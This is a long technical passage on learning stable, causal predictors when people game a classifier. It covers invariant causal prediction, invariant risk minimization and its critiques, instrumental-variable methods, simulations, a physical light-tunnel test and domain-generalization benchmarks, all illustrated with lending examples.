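| The decision-maker sees outcomes only for those it selects | Estimates describe the selected group, whose make-up also depends on rivals' rules | Approve a small random sample of applicants whom the rule would refuse |
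| Agents move beyond the range of the data | Past data do not determine the prediction | Count past records near each new combination of features |

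## Learning stable predictors from several environments

The results so far mostly assume that the bank knows which of its features are causes. Often it doesn't, and decision-makers who work with images or free text may have no recorded variable that could be a cause. But a bank may have records from several regions or years, and a relation that holds in all of them may also hold in the next region or year.

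### Testing every set of features

Peters and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. The outcome's causal parents are an invariant set as long as no intervention acts on the outcome or on a hidden common cause. The bank doesn't know the parents, so it tries every set of features:

1. For each set, including the empty one, it regresses the outcome on those features and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment.
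2. It discards the sets that fail.
3. It reports only the features that belong to every remaining set.

Suppose each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time. The set of true parents is then accepted at least 95% of the time, and whenever it is, every reported feature is a parent. The bank may miss some parents, but the chance that it reports any feature that isn't a parent is at most 5%.

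An example is the earlier chain of earnings Xc, financial health Y = Xc + ε and credit-file figure S = Y + η, now in three regions. In region A, Xc, ε and η each have variance 1. Region B is the same as A except that Xc has variance 4, and region C is the same as A except that everyone inflates S by 1.

| Features in the regression | Region B against A | Region C against A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails: variance of Y rises from 2 to 5 | Passes |
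| Xc | Passes | Passes |
| S | Fails: slope rises from 0.67 to 0.83 | Fails: intercept falls by 0.67 |
| Xc and S | Passes | Fails: intercept falls by 0.5 |

With regions A and B, the only feature that all the surviving sets share is Xc, earnings, so the bank correctly reports it. With A and C, the empty set survives, so the surviving sets share no feature and the bank reports nothing. The bank can use a change in an effect of the outcome to rule that feature out as a cause, but not to identify the causes. With only one region, the empty set always survives, so the bank again reports nothing.

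For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that unlimited data are enough to identify all the parents if, for each feature, some environment disturbs that feature alone. A single environment that randomly rescales the noise in all the features is also enough. The bank can create environments by splitting its records on something that repayment does not influence, such as the date of application. Splitting on whether a debt collector later called would invalidate the guarantee.

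The search takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. The bank can stop early if the empty set passes, or if two sets with no common feature pass, because the answer is then empty. It can also shorten the list of features beforehand with a regression on the pooled data.

### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes learning the features along with the predictor, because data such as photographs don't include a ready-made variable for "cow" that could be tested. In its motivating example, most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network learns to recognize the background and misclassifies a cow on a beach. If the link between cows and grass is stronger in one country's photographs than in another's, that is a sign that the link is unreliable.

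Let Φ be a representation, meaning a function that turns the raw data into features, and let w be a classifier that turns those features into a prediction. Write R_e for the expected loss in environment e. The objective has two levels:

minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w having the lowest possible R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

The constraint excludes any representation for which different environments would need different classifiers. For squared error and log loss, it requires the average outcome at each value of Φ to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. Among the representations that satisfy it, the outer level selects the one with the lowest total loss.

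Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem in each environment for every candidate Φ. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1, lets Φ make the whole prediction, and adds a penalty:

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (derivative of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss. In the chain example, the predictor (2/3)S has a derivative of zero in region A. In region B, the bank could reduce its error by multiplying the predictions by 1.25. The derivative there is −1.33, and the penalty is 1.78λ.

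Xc and (Xc + S)/2 both have no penalty in regions A and B, but (Xc + S)/2 has half the error. IRM would therefore select (Xc + S)/2, which uses the proxy S, whereas invariant causal prediction would report only Xc. The methods differ because IRM searches for the most accurate invariant predictor in the available data. It would need data from a region like C to detect that S is unreliable.

The best-known test of IRM uses coloured images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped, so a classifier that recognised every digit would be right 75% of the time. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way on the pooled images relied on colour, and its accuracy was 87% in training but 17% in the test. IRM achieved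 71% in training and 67% in the test, and a network given only grey images achieved 73% in the test.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by their accuracy in the test environment, which a bank can't do before it publishes its rule. They repeated the experiment with random settings and a squared-error loss. IRM generally had a lower test loss than ordinary training, but choosing settings using only the training environments would have selected a network that did worse in the test than predicting zero for every image.

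### How many environments IRM needs

For linear models, *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that invariance carries over to all environments if there are roughly d − r + d/r or more sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With 10 inputs and a rank of 5, that is about 7. The theorem doesn't establish what happens with fewer.

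In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model of classification in which some features have the same relation to the outcome in every environment, while the relation varies for d_e others. They find that with more than d_e environments, every informative linear solution ignores the unstable features, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer environments that differ in the usual way, some solution uses unstable features, satisfies the invariance constraint and has a lower training loss than the ideal predictor.

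In a small lending example, half of borrowers are good and half are bad. One stable feature averages +1 for good borrowers and −1 for bad ones. Two other features are proxies that vary between regions. Every feature has variance 1 within each group.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of proxy 1, good and bad borrowers | +2 and −2 | +1 and −1 |
| Average of proxy 2, good and bad borrowers | +1 and −1 | +2 and −2 |
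| Average of their sum | +3 and −3 | +3 and −3 |

Neither proxy is invariant, but their sum has the same distribution in both regions among good borrowers, and also among bad ones, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both regions. The sum alone classifies 98% of borrowers correctly, compared with 84% for the stable feature, so IRM would include it. If applicants then faked both proxies until good and bad borrowers looked alike, the sum would no longer help tell them apart. Data from a third region, where both proxies averaged +2 among good borrowers and −2 among bad ones, would have shown that the sum is not invariant, but a bank with 50 unstable proxies would need at least 51 regions.

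With nonlinear representations, even many environments may not be enough to learn a stable predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the stable features for cases close to a training environment and keeps all features for other cases. With 100 unstable features, a predictor using this representation can match the ideal one on all but about four in a million training cases, so its penalty is close to zero. In an environment far from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary predictor on almost all cases. If the unstable features' relation to the outcome reverses strongly enough there, it can be wrong on more than 97% of cases.

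This result proves that the objective can't reliably distinguish good predictors from bad ones, but not that training would find the bad one. It matters for lending because applicants who game the classifier can end up with features far from any in the old records.

### When the penalty accepts a proxy

Kamath and colleagues find a different fault, which more environments do not cure. They reduce the coloured digits to two inputs, shape and colour, each equal to +1 or −1. The label is also +1 or −1. Suppose shape is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, while colour is wrong with a probability β that varies. Let the prediction be a when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b when shape indicates +1 but colour indicates −1, with the signs reversed in the opposite cases. For squared error, the derivative in the penalty is zero when

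0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b = β(0.8a² − 0.8b² − a + b)

Both sides are linear in β, so if they agree at two values of β, they agree at every value. Adding environments beyond the first two therefore rules out no further predictors. One solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. Another is a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, which depends heavily on colour.

The second solution isn't invariant in the sense of the original objective. When shape and colour both indicate +1, the average label is 0.95 at β = 0.2 and 0 at β = 0.9, but the prediction is 0.96 in both environments. The penalty doesn't detect this because it measures only whether scaling all predictions together would reduce the loss. In the table, the training environments have β = 0.2 and 0.25, and the loss is half the squared error.

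| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the penalty's condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical condition leads to a predictor that relies more on colour than one produced by ordinary training. It did less harm when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions. IRMv1 and ordinary training then performed about equally in the test.

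Even the full constraint can lead to a poor choice when several predictors satisfy it. In another of their examples, two predictors are invariant. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss that ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second predictor's loss is near the low end of that range in all the training environments, IRM picks it despite its higher worst-case loss.

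Small sampling differences can also break exact invariance. If the true error rate of shape is 25% in three environments but the sample rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, the exact version of the practical condition leaves only the predictor that outputs zero for everyone. A moderate penalty allows such differences, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose its strength λ.

### Repairs since 2021

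Later researchers have tried to fix both the training and the criterion. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) finds that, in the two-input problem, the quantity being minimized often rises before it falls on the way from the ordinary solution to the invariant one. Gradient-based training with IRMv1 or either of two related penalties can therefore get stuck.

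*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) replaces the criterion with a requirement that the average prediction among cases with the same outcome be equal across environments. On one version of the coloured digits, its method, MRI, had a best test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.24 for an ideal benchmark. One way of training IRMv1 gave a loss of 0.69 on every classification task, the same as predicting 50% for every case.

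MRI's criterion suits the coloured digits because the mix of shapes is the same in every environment. But in the earlier lending table, when 200 low earners raised their incomes, the share of high earners among those who repaid rose from 67% to 82%. A predictor based on income would fail MRI's criterion, even though income was the causal feature and the repayment rate at each income stayed the same.

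In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) reinterpret IRM's penalty as a measure of how much the loss varies as the classifier changes. They propose a version that allows a wider range of losses and representations, but it still requires additional conditions to work in new environments.

Two methods from 2025 still use information a bank would not have. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) uses data from the test environment to choose among its trained models whenever the correlations change. *GRIT* (2025) uses 256 pairs of images, each pair showing the same digit in both colours. The equivalent in lending would be pairs of applicants who differ only in whether they have a credit line, labelled as equally likely to repay. A bank could label them this way only if it already knew that the credit line was a proxy.

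### Why a proxy can look invariant until the bank uses it

Records from before deployment contain no responses to the new rule, so a proxy can pass every test in the old environments. In the lending model, suppose two regions differ only in the share of people with family backing, 50% in region A and 80% in region B. A shared credit line still coincides with backing in both regions.

| What the bank knows | Repayment rates in region A | Repayment rates in region B | Invariant? |
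|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 72% | No |
| Income, low or high | 40%, 80% | 52%, 92% | No |
| Credit line, without or with | 40%, 80% | 40%, 80% | Yes |
| Both | 20%, 60%, 60%, 100% | 20%, 60%, 60%, 100% | Yes |

Invariant causal prediction would report the credit line as the only cause of repayment. IRM would use both features, because together they give the lowest loss. The regions differ in a hidden common cause, which violates the assumptions of Peters and colleagues, but the bank can't see this in its records. Once the bank approves people for having a credit line, others buy access to one, and having a line becomes a less reliable predictor of repayment, as in the earlier example.

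The bank needs an environment in which applicants have a reason to buy a line. More regions like those it already has would not help, because the line would be equally reliable in all of them.

Even data collected under earlier scoring rules may be misleading. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that changes continuously with a parameter between 0 and 1, yet data from infinitely many environments below 1/4 are not enough to identify which predictors are invariant above it. Strategic behaviour can create such a family. Suppose the parameter is the weight the bank gives credit lines, and buying one is worthwhile only at weights above 1/4. All rules with lower weights then generate the same data, in which having a credit line predicts well.

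Kamath and colleagues also prove that two typical environments are enough to find the invariant predictors when the data have finitely many possible values and every probability is an analytic function of the parameter. An analytic function's behaviour on a small interval determines it everywhere. The probabilities are not analytic if gaming suddenly becomes worthwhile at some value of the parameter.

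### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that looking directly for a rule that makes the bank's applicants improve is no easier than answering the causal question, because any procedure that could reliably design such rules could also discover causal directions.

Their earlier hiring example illustrates the reduction. Suppose open-source contributions and skill are correlated, there is no hidden common cause, and candidates can change only their contributions. An analyst uses the procedure to look for a rule based on contributions that raises skill. Such a rule exists only if contributing makes people better engineers, so the result shows whether contributing causes skill or skill causes contributing. Miller and colleagues extend the argument to larger causal graphs.

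In 2020 Yonadav Shavit, Benjamin Edelman and Brian Axelrod overcame this obstacle for linear models. In their method, the decision-maker tries a sequence of rules and observes how agents respond, so each rule is an experiment. They considered three aims: predicting outcomes accurately after agents respond, improving those outcomes, and estimating the causal effects. The best rule can differ between these aims, so a bank has to choose its aim before it uses the results.

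### How gaming can reveal the causes

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) also concludes that strategic agents may help a learner understand the problem's underlying structure. For instance, suppose income X and a credit-file figure S are always equal in the old records, and financial health is X plus independent noise. The bank can't tell from these records which figure matters, because any weights on X and S that sum to 1 give the same predictions.

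If the bank gives each figure a weight of 1/2, applicants may inflate S because that is easier than earning more. X and S, which the bank could not have told apart before, now differ, and financial health still follows X. A regression on the old and new records together therefore gives X a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0.

This regression works only if no hidden common cause links the features to the outcome. When one does, *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021), by Keegan Harris and colleagues, describes the method from the college example, which uses the published rules as instruments. An instrument is a variable that changes the features, affects the outcome only through them, and is unrelated to the outcome's unrecorded causes.

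A linear version of the model for applicant t is

x_t = b_t + M_t θ_t
y_t = β · x_t + o_t

Here θ_t contains the weights in the rule she saw, b_t her features before she responded, and M_t how far she moves each feature per unit of weight. The causal effects are β, and o_t is everything else that affects her outcome. An ordinary regression of y on x is biased when b_t and o_t are related, as they were in the earlier health example. Two-stage least squares avoids the bias as follows:

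1. Regress each feature on the published weights. The fitted values x̂_t vary only because the rules varied.
2. Regress the outcome on the fitted values x̂_t. The coefficients are estimates of β.

In the health example, where Y = X + U and income was initially X = U + V, the ordinary slope was 1.5 and the causal effect was 1. Suppose the bank publishes a weight of 1 on income to one large group and a weight of 2 to another, and applicants raise their incomes by exactly the weight they see. Average income and average financial health are then both higher by 1 in the second group than in the first. Dividing the difference in health by the difference in income gives an estimated effect of 1, while the ordinary slope within each group is still 1.5.

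*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* writes the estimation error as

(Σ θ_t (x_t − b̄)ᵀ)⁻¹ Σ θ_t (o_t − ō)

where b̄ and ō are averages. The error is small if the published weights are unrelated to the unrecorded causes and have a large effect on the features. In practice, the method needs several assumptions:

- The groups that see different rules must be alike in their unrecorded causes. If a health crisis lowered U by 0.5 for everyone in the second group, that group's average income would be 1.5 and its average financial health 1, the same as the first group's. The bank would conclude that income has no effect. It can avoid this error by assigning the rules at random during the same period.
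- The rule must affect the outcome only through the recorded features. If a higher score also brings a lower interest rate, people may repay more easily without having changed anything.
- The rules must move the features in enough independent directions. Two rules can identify the effect of one feature, but separating m effects takes at least m + 1 rules.
- The causal effects must be linear and the same for everyone, or the estimate will describe only the people who respond.
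- The bank must observe outcomes for everyone who responds, because selection can bias the comparison, as in the college example.

The estimate also depends on what applicants do. If half of each reported rise in income were false, average financial health would rise by only half as much as recorded income, and the estimated effect would be 0.5. That estimate would correctly describe how this response to the rule affects financial health, but it would understate the effect of a real raise.

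Peters and colleagues show that the invariance approach can sometimes replace two-stage least squares. Suppose a new rule causes random changes in applicants' incomes that have mean zero and are unrelated to U. Incomes become more spread out, but their average stays the same, so two-stage least squares can't estimate the causal effect. The bank can still find it, because the variance of Y − cX is the same before and after the rule only if c equals the causal effect, which is 1 here. With many features, searching for such coefficients is computationally hard.

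### What it costs to learn from deployed rules

A bank that experiments must sometimes publish rules that it expects to predict badly. In the example, a weight of 1.5 gives the lowest squared error, 0.5, if the bank corrects the intercept for the average response. Weights of 1 and 2 each give an error of 1, but the bank needs about 800 applicants under each of them to estimate the causal effect with a standard error of 0.05.

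| Published weights | Squared error per applicant | Applicants needed in total | Total extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 1.45 and 1.55 | 0.505 | 160,000 | 800 |

Making the rules more alike reduces the error per applicant, but the bank then needs so many more applicants that the total error is the same. A large lender can spread that error over many applicants, whereas a small one has to use very different rules or wait a long time for enough applicants.

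Getting this information may not be worthwhile for a bank that only wants accurate predictions. If everyone responds by the same amount, the bank can keep the slope of 1.5 and correct the intercept. The causal effect is more useful for predicting how outcomes will change under an untried rule, or for choosing a rule that encourages applicants to improve.

The experiment also harms some applicants. To learn that shared credit lines don't improve repayment, the bank has to reward people for buying them. Of the 200 buyers in the earlier example, 120 would default, having paid for the line and then taken on a loan they could not repay. Random assignment also means that two identical applicants can face different rules, which a lender may find hard to justify to them or to a regulator.

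A pilot with a small random sample limits these losses, provided the participants know the rule used to judge them and have time to respond. But with five-year loans, some defaults will take years to appear, and by then applicants may have found ways of gaming the rule that no one used in the pilot.

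## Simulations and a physical test rig

A bank's records show whether an applicant repaid, but not whether she would have repaid with a different income. Researchers who simulate people's responses to a classifier supply these missing outcomes by writing an equation and using it to calculate the outcome for everyone who changes their features. When they write the equation, they choose which features are causes. Simulations can therefore show how large the gains and losses are and how well predictors work with limited data, but not whether income really causes repayment.

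### Small and large responses

Góis and colleagues simulated their causal graph with one causal feature, one proxy and an unrecorded binary variable. They computed how agents would respond to each linear rule in a grid and kept the rule with the fewest errors after agents responded. Across three datasets of 20,000 points, the best rule used the proxy when agents' budgets were small, but its weight on the proxy fell to zero as budgets grew, as their zero-error theorem predicts.

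In a further simulation, agents had a larger budget than the decision-maker had planned for. Rules restricted to the causal feature remained accurate, and they made no errors if the planned budget was at least the max-gap. Rules that relied on the proxy performed badly. However, a search over both features also produces a rule that ignores the proxy when the planned budget is large. The restriction therefore protects a decision-maker who would otherwise have planned for too small a response.

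Góis and colleagues repeated the tests with more realistic features, using applicants' incomes and ages from a public credit dataset. They treated income as the cause and age as the proxy, and generated the unrecorded variable and repayment from their own equations. The results followed the same pattern. But only the distribution of incomes and ages came from real data, and the simulated applicants could change their age by accepting a penalty, which real applicants can't do.

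Kühne and colleagues simulated the five-feature graph from their running example, in which agents can shift a cause, X1, and an effect, X4. The linear version includes these equations:

Y = X1 + 0.8·X2 + 0.4·ε_Y
X3 = 1.2·Y + 0.5·ε_3
X4 = 1.4·Y + 0.55·X2 + 0.2·ε_4

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and X5 is an effect of X4. The agent was a pair of neural networks that learned how far to shift X1 and X4, each by at most b. Its objective was low predictions in some tests and a large error in others.

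An agent that wants low predictions from the all-feature predictor does best by lowering both X1 and X4 by b for everyone. Lowering X1 causes no error, because Y falls with it. From the equations, we can work out the expected squared errors:

| Features used | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal parents (X1, X2) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable blanket (X1, X2, X3) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
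| All five | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Before anyone responds, the causal predictor's error is about ten times that of the all-feature predictor. The all-feature predictor loses this advantage at a shift of 0.66, a fifth of X4's standard deviation. In the earlier example with one cause and one proxy, that took a shift of about four fifths of a standard deviation. Because X4 follows Y closely, the all-feature predictor gives it a large weight, and even a small shift in X4 causes a large error.

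The trained agents, averaged over 10 runs, produced the same pattern. The errors of the two stable predictors stayed constant, while the all-feature predictor did well under weak interventions and badly under strong ones. The results were almost identical when each simulated person chose her own shift.

Which classifier does better also depends on which feature is easier to change. Góis and colleagues trained classifiers on data from before agents responded and compared their cross-entropy afterward. When the proxy was much easier to change than the cause, the classifier that used both features did far worse than the causal classifier. When the cause was much easier to change, agents mostly changed the cause, the proxy stayed informative, and the causal classifier did slightly worse. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, which probably contributes to this asymmetry.

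### Real features with simulated outcomes

Horowitz and Rosenfeld built their larger tests from two real datasets, one of card transactions, some of them fraudulent, and one of social network users, some of them spammers. They chose some features to be causes and hid the rest, then trained a model on the original labels and treated it as the true equation for the outcome. To make proxies, they mixed a few of the hidden features at random.

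The fraud test had six causes, 16 hidden features and six proxies. The spam test had three causes, 12 hidden features and two proxies. Most of the recorded fraud features are the output of a statistical transformation, so calling six of them causes is a stipulation. The dataset has only 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, so Horowitz and Rosenfeld generated more from a statistical model.

They set the cost of moving so that about half the people moved in the first round. Methods that learn over time started with 1,000 unaltered records and received 200 altered ones in each of 10 rounds. The table shows average accuracy over 15 random splits of the data.

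| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, if nobody responded | 77.5% | 91.2% |
| Ordinary training, after the response | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| All features, retrained on all data so far | 71.6% | 78.7% |
| Causal features only, retrained on all data so far | 63.6% | 79.1% |
| Anticipates moves but assumes outcomes stay fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Anticipates moves and changes in outcomes, with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% |

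The causal-only method had the lowest accuracy on card fraud, below even ordinary training, which ignored how people respond to the classifier. Its accuracy would have been 74.7% if nobody had responded, but it lost 11 percentage points when they did, about as many as ordinary training lost. On spam, it lost 8 points and ordinary training lost 16.

Crowding at the cutoff is a likely reason for the losses. The causal-only method retrains after people respond but does not account for how they will respond next, so it does not set a stricter cutoff in advance. Horowitz and Rosenfeld did not test a method that used only causes and also accounted for future responses, so their results don't establish how well the best causal predictor would have done.

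The two methods that retrain on all data so far show the effect of dropping the proxies most clearly, because they differ only in their features. The next table compares them at different costs of moving.

| Cost of moving | Fraud, causes only | Fraud, all features | Spam, causes only | Spam, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main setting | 60.8% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 72.9% |
| Main setting | 63.6% | 71.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
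| Double | 64.9% | 73.6% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| Four times | 66.6% | 74.8% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

On spam, dropping the proxies helped when features were easy to change and hurt when they were hard to change, as the theory suggests. On card fraud, dropping them lowered performance by at least 8 points at every setting, so the information in the proxies mattered more than the protection from gaming.

The algorithm that anticipates both kinds of change was more accurate after people responded than ordinary training would have been if nobody had responded. On card fraud, it led 13.8% of people to change from a bad outcome to a good one, which made them easier to classify correctly. However, the average payoff, which is the benefit from the decision minus the cost of moving, was −0.65 under this algorithm and 0.25 under ordinary training. In simulations with a budget of 0.3, Góis and colleagues confirmed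 that this conflict between accuracy and payoff can disappear when agents lose enough from being wrongly approved.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested what happens when the decision-maker mislabels some causes as proxies and some proxies as causes. Their algorithm lost accuracy slowly as the number of mislabelled features grew, but quickly when the same features were discarded instead. With every feature mislabelled, it did about as well on fraud as the method that assumes fixed outcomes, and still did better on spam. A bank that is unsure whether a feature is a cause may therefore lose more accuracy by dropping the feature than by mislabelling it, at least if the bank anticipates how people will respond.

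### When a proxy is the best feature to use

In one of Horowitz and Rosenfeld's smaller simulations, the best rule used only the proxy. Outcomes were good only in a small region. If the rule rewarded a change in the causal feature, people who started in that region moved out of it and their outcomes became bad. Changing the proxy did not affect the outcome, so a rule based on it let people seek approval without harming themselves. Ordinary training and the method that assumes fixed outcomes were each right 50% of the time. The algorithm that models outcomes found the proxy-only rule after several rounds.

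In the spam test, Horowitz and Rosenfeld similarly made one causal feature beneficial up to a point and harmful beyond it, where there were few records. The method that assumes fixed outcomes led people to increase this feature too far, and 7.2% of them went from a good outcome to a bad one. Its accuracy would have been 91.2% if outcomes had been fixed, as it assumes, but was actually 84.0%.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld chose the equations in these cases to make a point, so the cases don't show how often such traps occur. They do show that causes are not always preferable to proxies. For instance, a lender that rewarded longer working hours might push some borrowers into exhaustion and default, whereas one that rewarded a harmless proxy would not.

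### Errors that agents can find

Even a stable predictor has to be estimated from data, and agents can exploit mistakes in the estimate. Kühne and colleagues studied this in a nonlinear version of their simulation, where the decision-maker trained neural networks on 50,000 observations. The expected squared error of an estimated predictor based on an invariant set is

error of the ideal predictor + average squared gap between the estimate and the ideal

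When the limit on agents' shifts rose from 0.25 to 1, the causal predictor's error increased slightly. The ideal causal predictor has an error of 0.16 whatever agents do, so the whole increase came from estimation. Agents can move to feature values where the estimated predictor differs greatly from the ideal one.

The stable blanket's error also rose slightly, but about 80% of that increase would have occurred even with a perfect estimate. Agents lowered X1 for most people, which moved Y into a range where X3 was less informative. In this version, X3 equals tanh(1.2·Y) + 0.45·Y² plus noise, and its curve is almost flat near Y = −0.7, so nearby values of Y in that range are hard to tell apart using X3. The stable blanket still predicted better than the causal parents throughout.

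As the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 to 50,000 observations, the errors of the two stable predictors became steadier, but the all-feature predictor remained sensitive to strong interventions.

Moving people to unfamiliar feature values can also help the decision-maker. Another simulation by Horowitz and Rosenfeld had two groups with good outcomes and two with bad ones, placed so that no straight line could separate good from bad. A classifier trained the ordinary way was right half the time. The best rule led one of the groups with bad outcomes to move to a region where its outcomes became good. A straight line could then separate good from bad, and accuracy reached 100%. The algorithm found this rule only when its objective rewarded such exploration.

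### A programmed agent in a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also ran a game on a physical device, so they did not have to write all the equations themselves. They used a light tunnel from the Causal Chambers, a set of computer-controlled devices that Juan Gamella and colleagues built for testing AI methods. A coloured lamp shines along the tunnel onto three pairs of sensors, and each pair measures infrared and visible light.

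The outcome was whether the first infrared sensor read above 12,500. The predictors could use the lamp's red, green and blue settings and the readings from the second and third pairs of sensors. The agent could alter only the third pair's readings, by switching on a small infrared light above those sensors and rotating a polarizing filter.

The three training environments had 10,000 observations each. In one, the extra light and the filter played no part. In the other two, they responded to the outcome with different strengths, which made the third infrared sensor a useful but unstable proxy.

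The agent's objective was a low average prediction. There were 49 possible settings of the light and filter, some of which reversed the relation seen in training. For each setting, the agent queried the predictor on 500 observations, and Kühne and colleagues measured the error on another 500. They varied how many settings the agent could choose from, adding those closest to a reference setting first. Even in the strongest reported test, the agent could choose from only 24 settings, and the only reversals among them were at the weakest strength.

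The agent substantially lowered the average prediction only when the predictor used all the features. With a wide choice of settings, that predictor also had the highest error of the five Kühne and colleagues compared. A wider range of reversals could have done more damage.

Data from the device also revealed a mistake in the causal graph. The device's documentation describes some of the causal links but warns that others may exist. If the documented links were complete, the sensor readings would be independent given the lamp's settings, and the stable blanket would contain only those settings. Statistical tests rejected this independence in most training environments, and for every pair of sensors tested when the data were pooled. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light, in which case the stable blanket would also include the second pair of sensors.

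A method that did not use the graph gave the same answer. It checked all 128 subsets of the seven features for those that were both invariant across the training environments and sufficiently predictive. Only the subset made up of the lamp's settings and the second pair of sensors passed. Once the agent could choose from at least five settings, the predictor using this subset tied for the lowest error with one for which Kühne and colleagues had picked the same features by hand. The predictor based only on the lamp, the outcome's recorded cause, had a higher error even at the reference setting.

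This is stronger evidence than a simulation would give for choosing features by testing invariance, because real physics produced the relation between the lamp and the sensors, and the graph inferred from the documentation was probably wrong. But the agent could only game the predictor, because it could not change the lamp and the device had determined the outcome before the agent acted. The game therefore did not test whether a causal predictor stays accurate when people change a real cause.

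The training data also gave the method an advantage that a bank may not have. The extra light and the filter already varied across the three environments, much as the agent would later vary them, so the tests could detect that the third pair of sensors was unreliable. The two regions in the earlier lending example had no such variation, so a credit line passed the same kind of test.

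## Benchmark tests on real data from different domains

Census surveys, hospital records and school software provide real rather than simulated outcomes. Researchers can test whether causal features help on such data by training predictors in some regions, hospitals or schools and testing them in others. But the people in these records were not responding to a predictor, so the tests measure how well predictors work despite differences between places and groups. Those differences may not resemble the changes that occur when people game a predictor.

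### Ordinary training against IRM on images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each split into domains such as photographs and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain of a dataset, tested on the one left out, and averaged the results over every choice of test domain. They compared ordinary training, which minimizes average error on the pooled images, with IRM and seven other methods. They used the same network architectures for every method and tried each with 20 random combinations of settings. The comparison required training 45,900 networks.

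| Datasets | Basis for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Accuracy in the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| All seven | Accuracy in the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Coloured digits | Accuracy in the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Coloured digits | Accuracy in the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way the settings were chosen. IRM's small lead in the second row comes entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, ordinary training averages about 1.8 points higher than IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept using test-domain data to choose settings as a valid benchmark.

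The link between a proxy and the label reverses only in the coloured digits. In the other datasets, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right. A cartoon of a dog, for example, is still labelled "dog". *OoD Bench* (2022) calls a change in the kinds of image "diversity shift" and a change in the links "correlation shift", and notes that most research had concentrated on diversity shift. IRM is designed for correlation shift, so its lower average accuracy on the other six datasets is weak evidence against it, but better evidence that people who work with such images gain little from using it.

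### Sixteen tasks about people

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features directly on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The tasks use tabular data on subjects such as income, voting, diabetes, hospital deaths and college completion. Fourteen of them come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt. In each task, the test domain is a group left out of the training data, such as a region, a racial group or a set of schools.

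Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it.
- The arguably causal set contains all the causal features. It adds those that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
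- A feature is anti-causal if it is almost certainly an effect of the outcome and it is hard to argue the reverse.

The remaining features have no obvious direct causal link to the outcome. The income task is to predict whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000. The test data come from New England, and the training data come from other divisions of the United States.

| Group | Number | Features |
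|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 11 | Education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, weeks worked, worked last week, on layoff, state, English ability, citizenship, recent childbirth |
| Anti-causal | 3 | Self-purchased health insurance, Medicaid or similar aid, looking for work |
| Other | 5 | Marital status, employer health insurance, Medicare, relationship to the survey's reference person, survey year |

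Education raises pay, but Nastl and Hardt leave it out of the strict causal set because people also need money to pay for college. They leave out occupation and working hours for similar reasons, so the strict set lacks the features that most obviously determine income.

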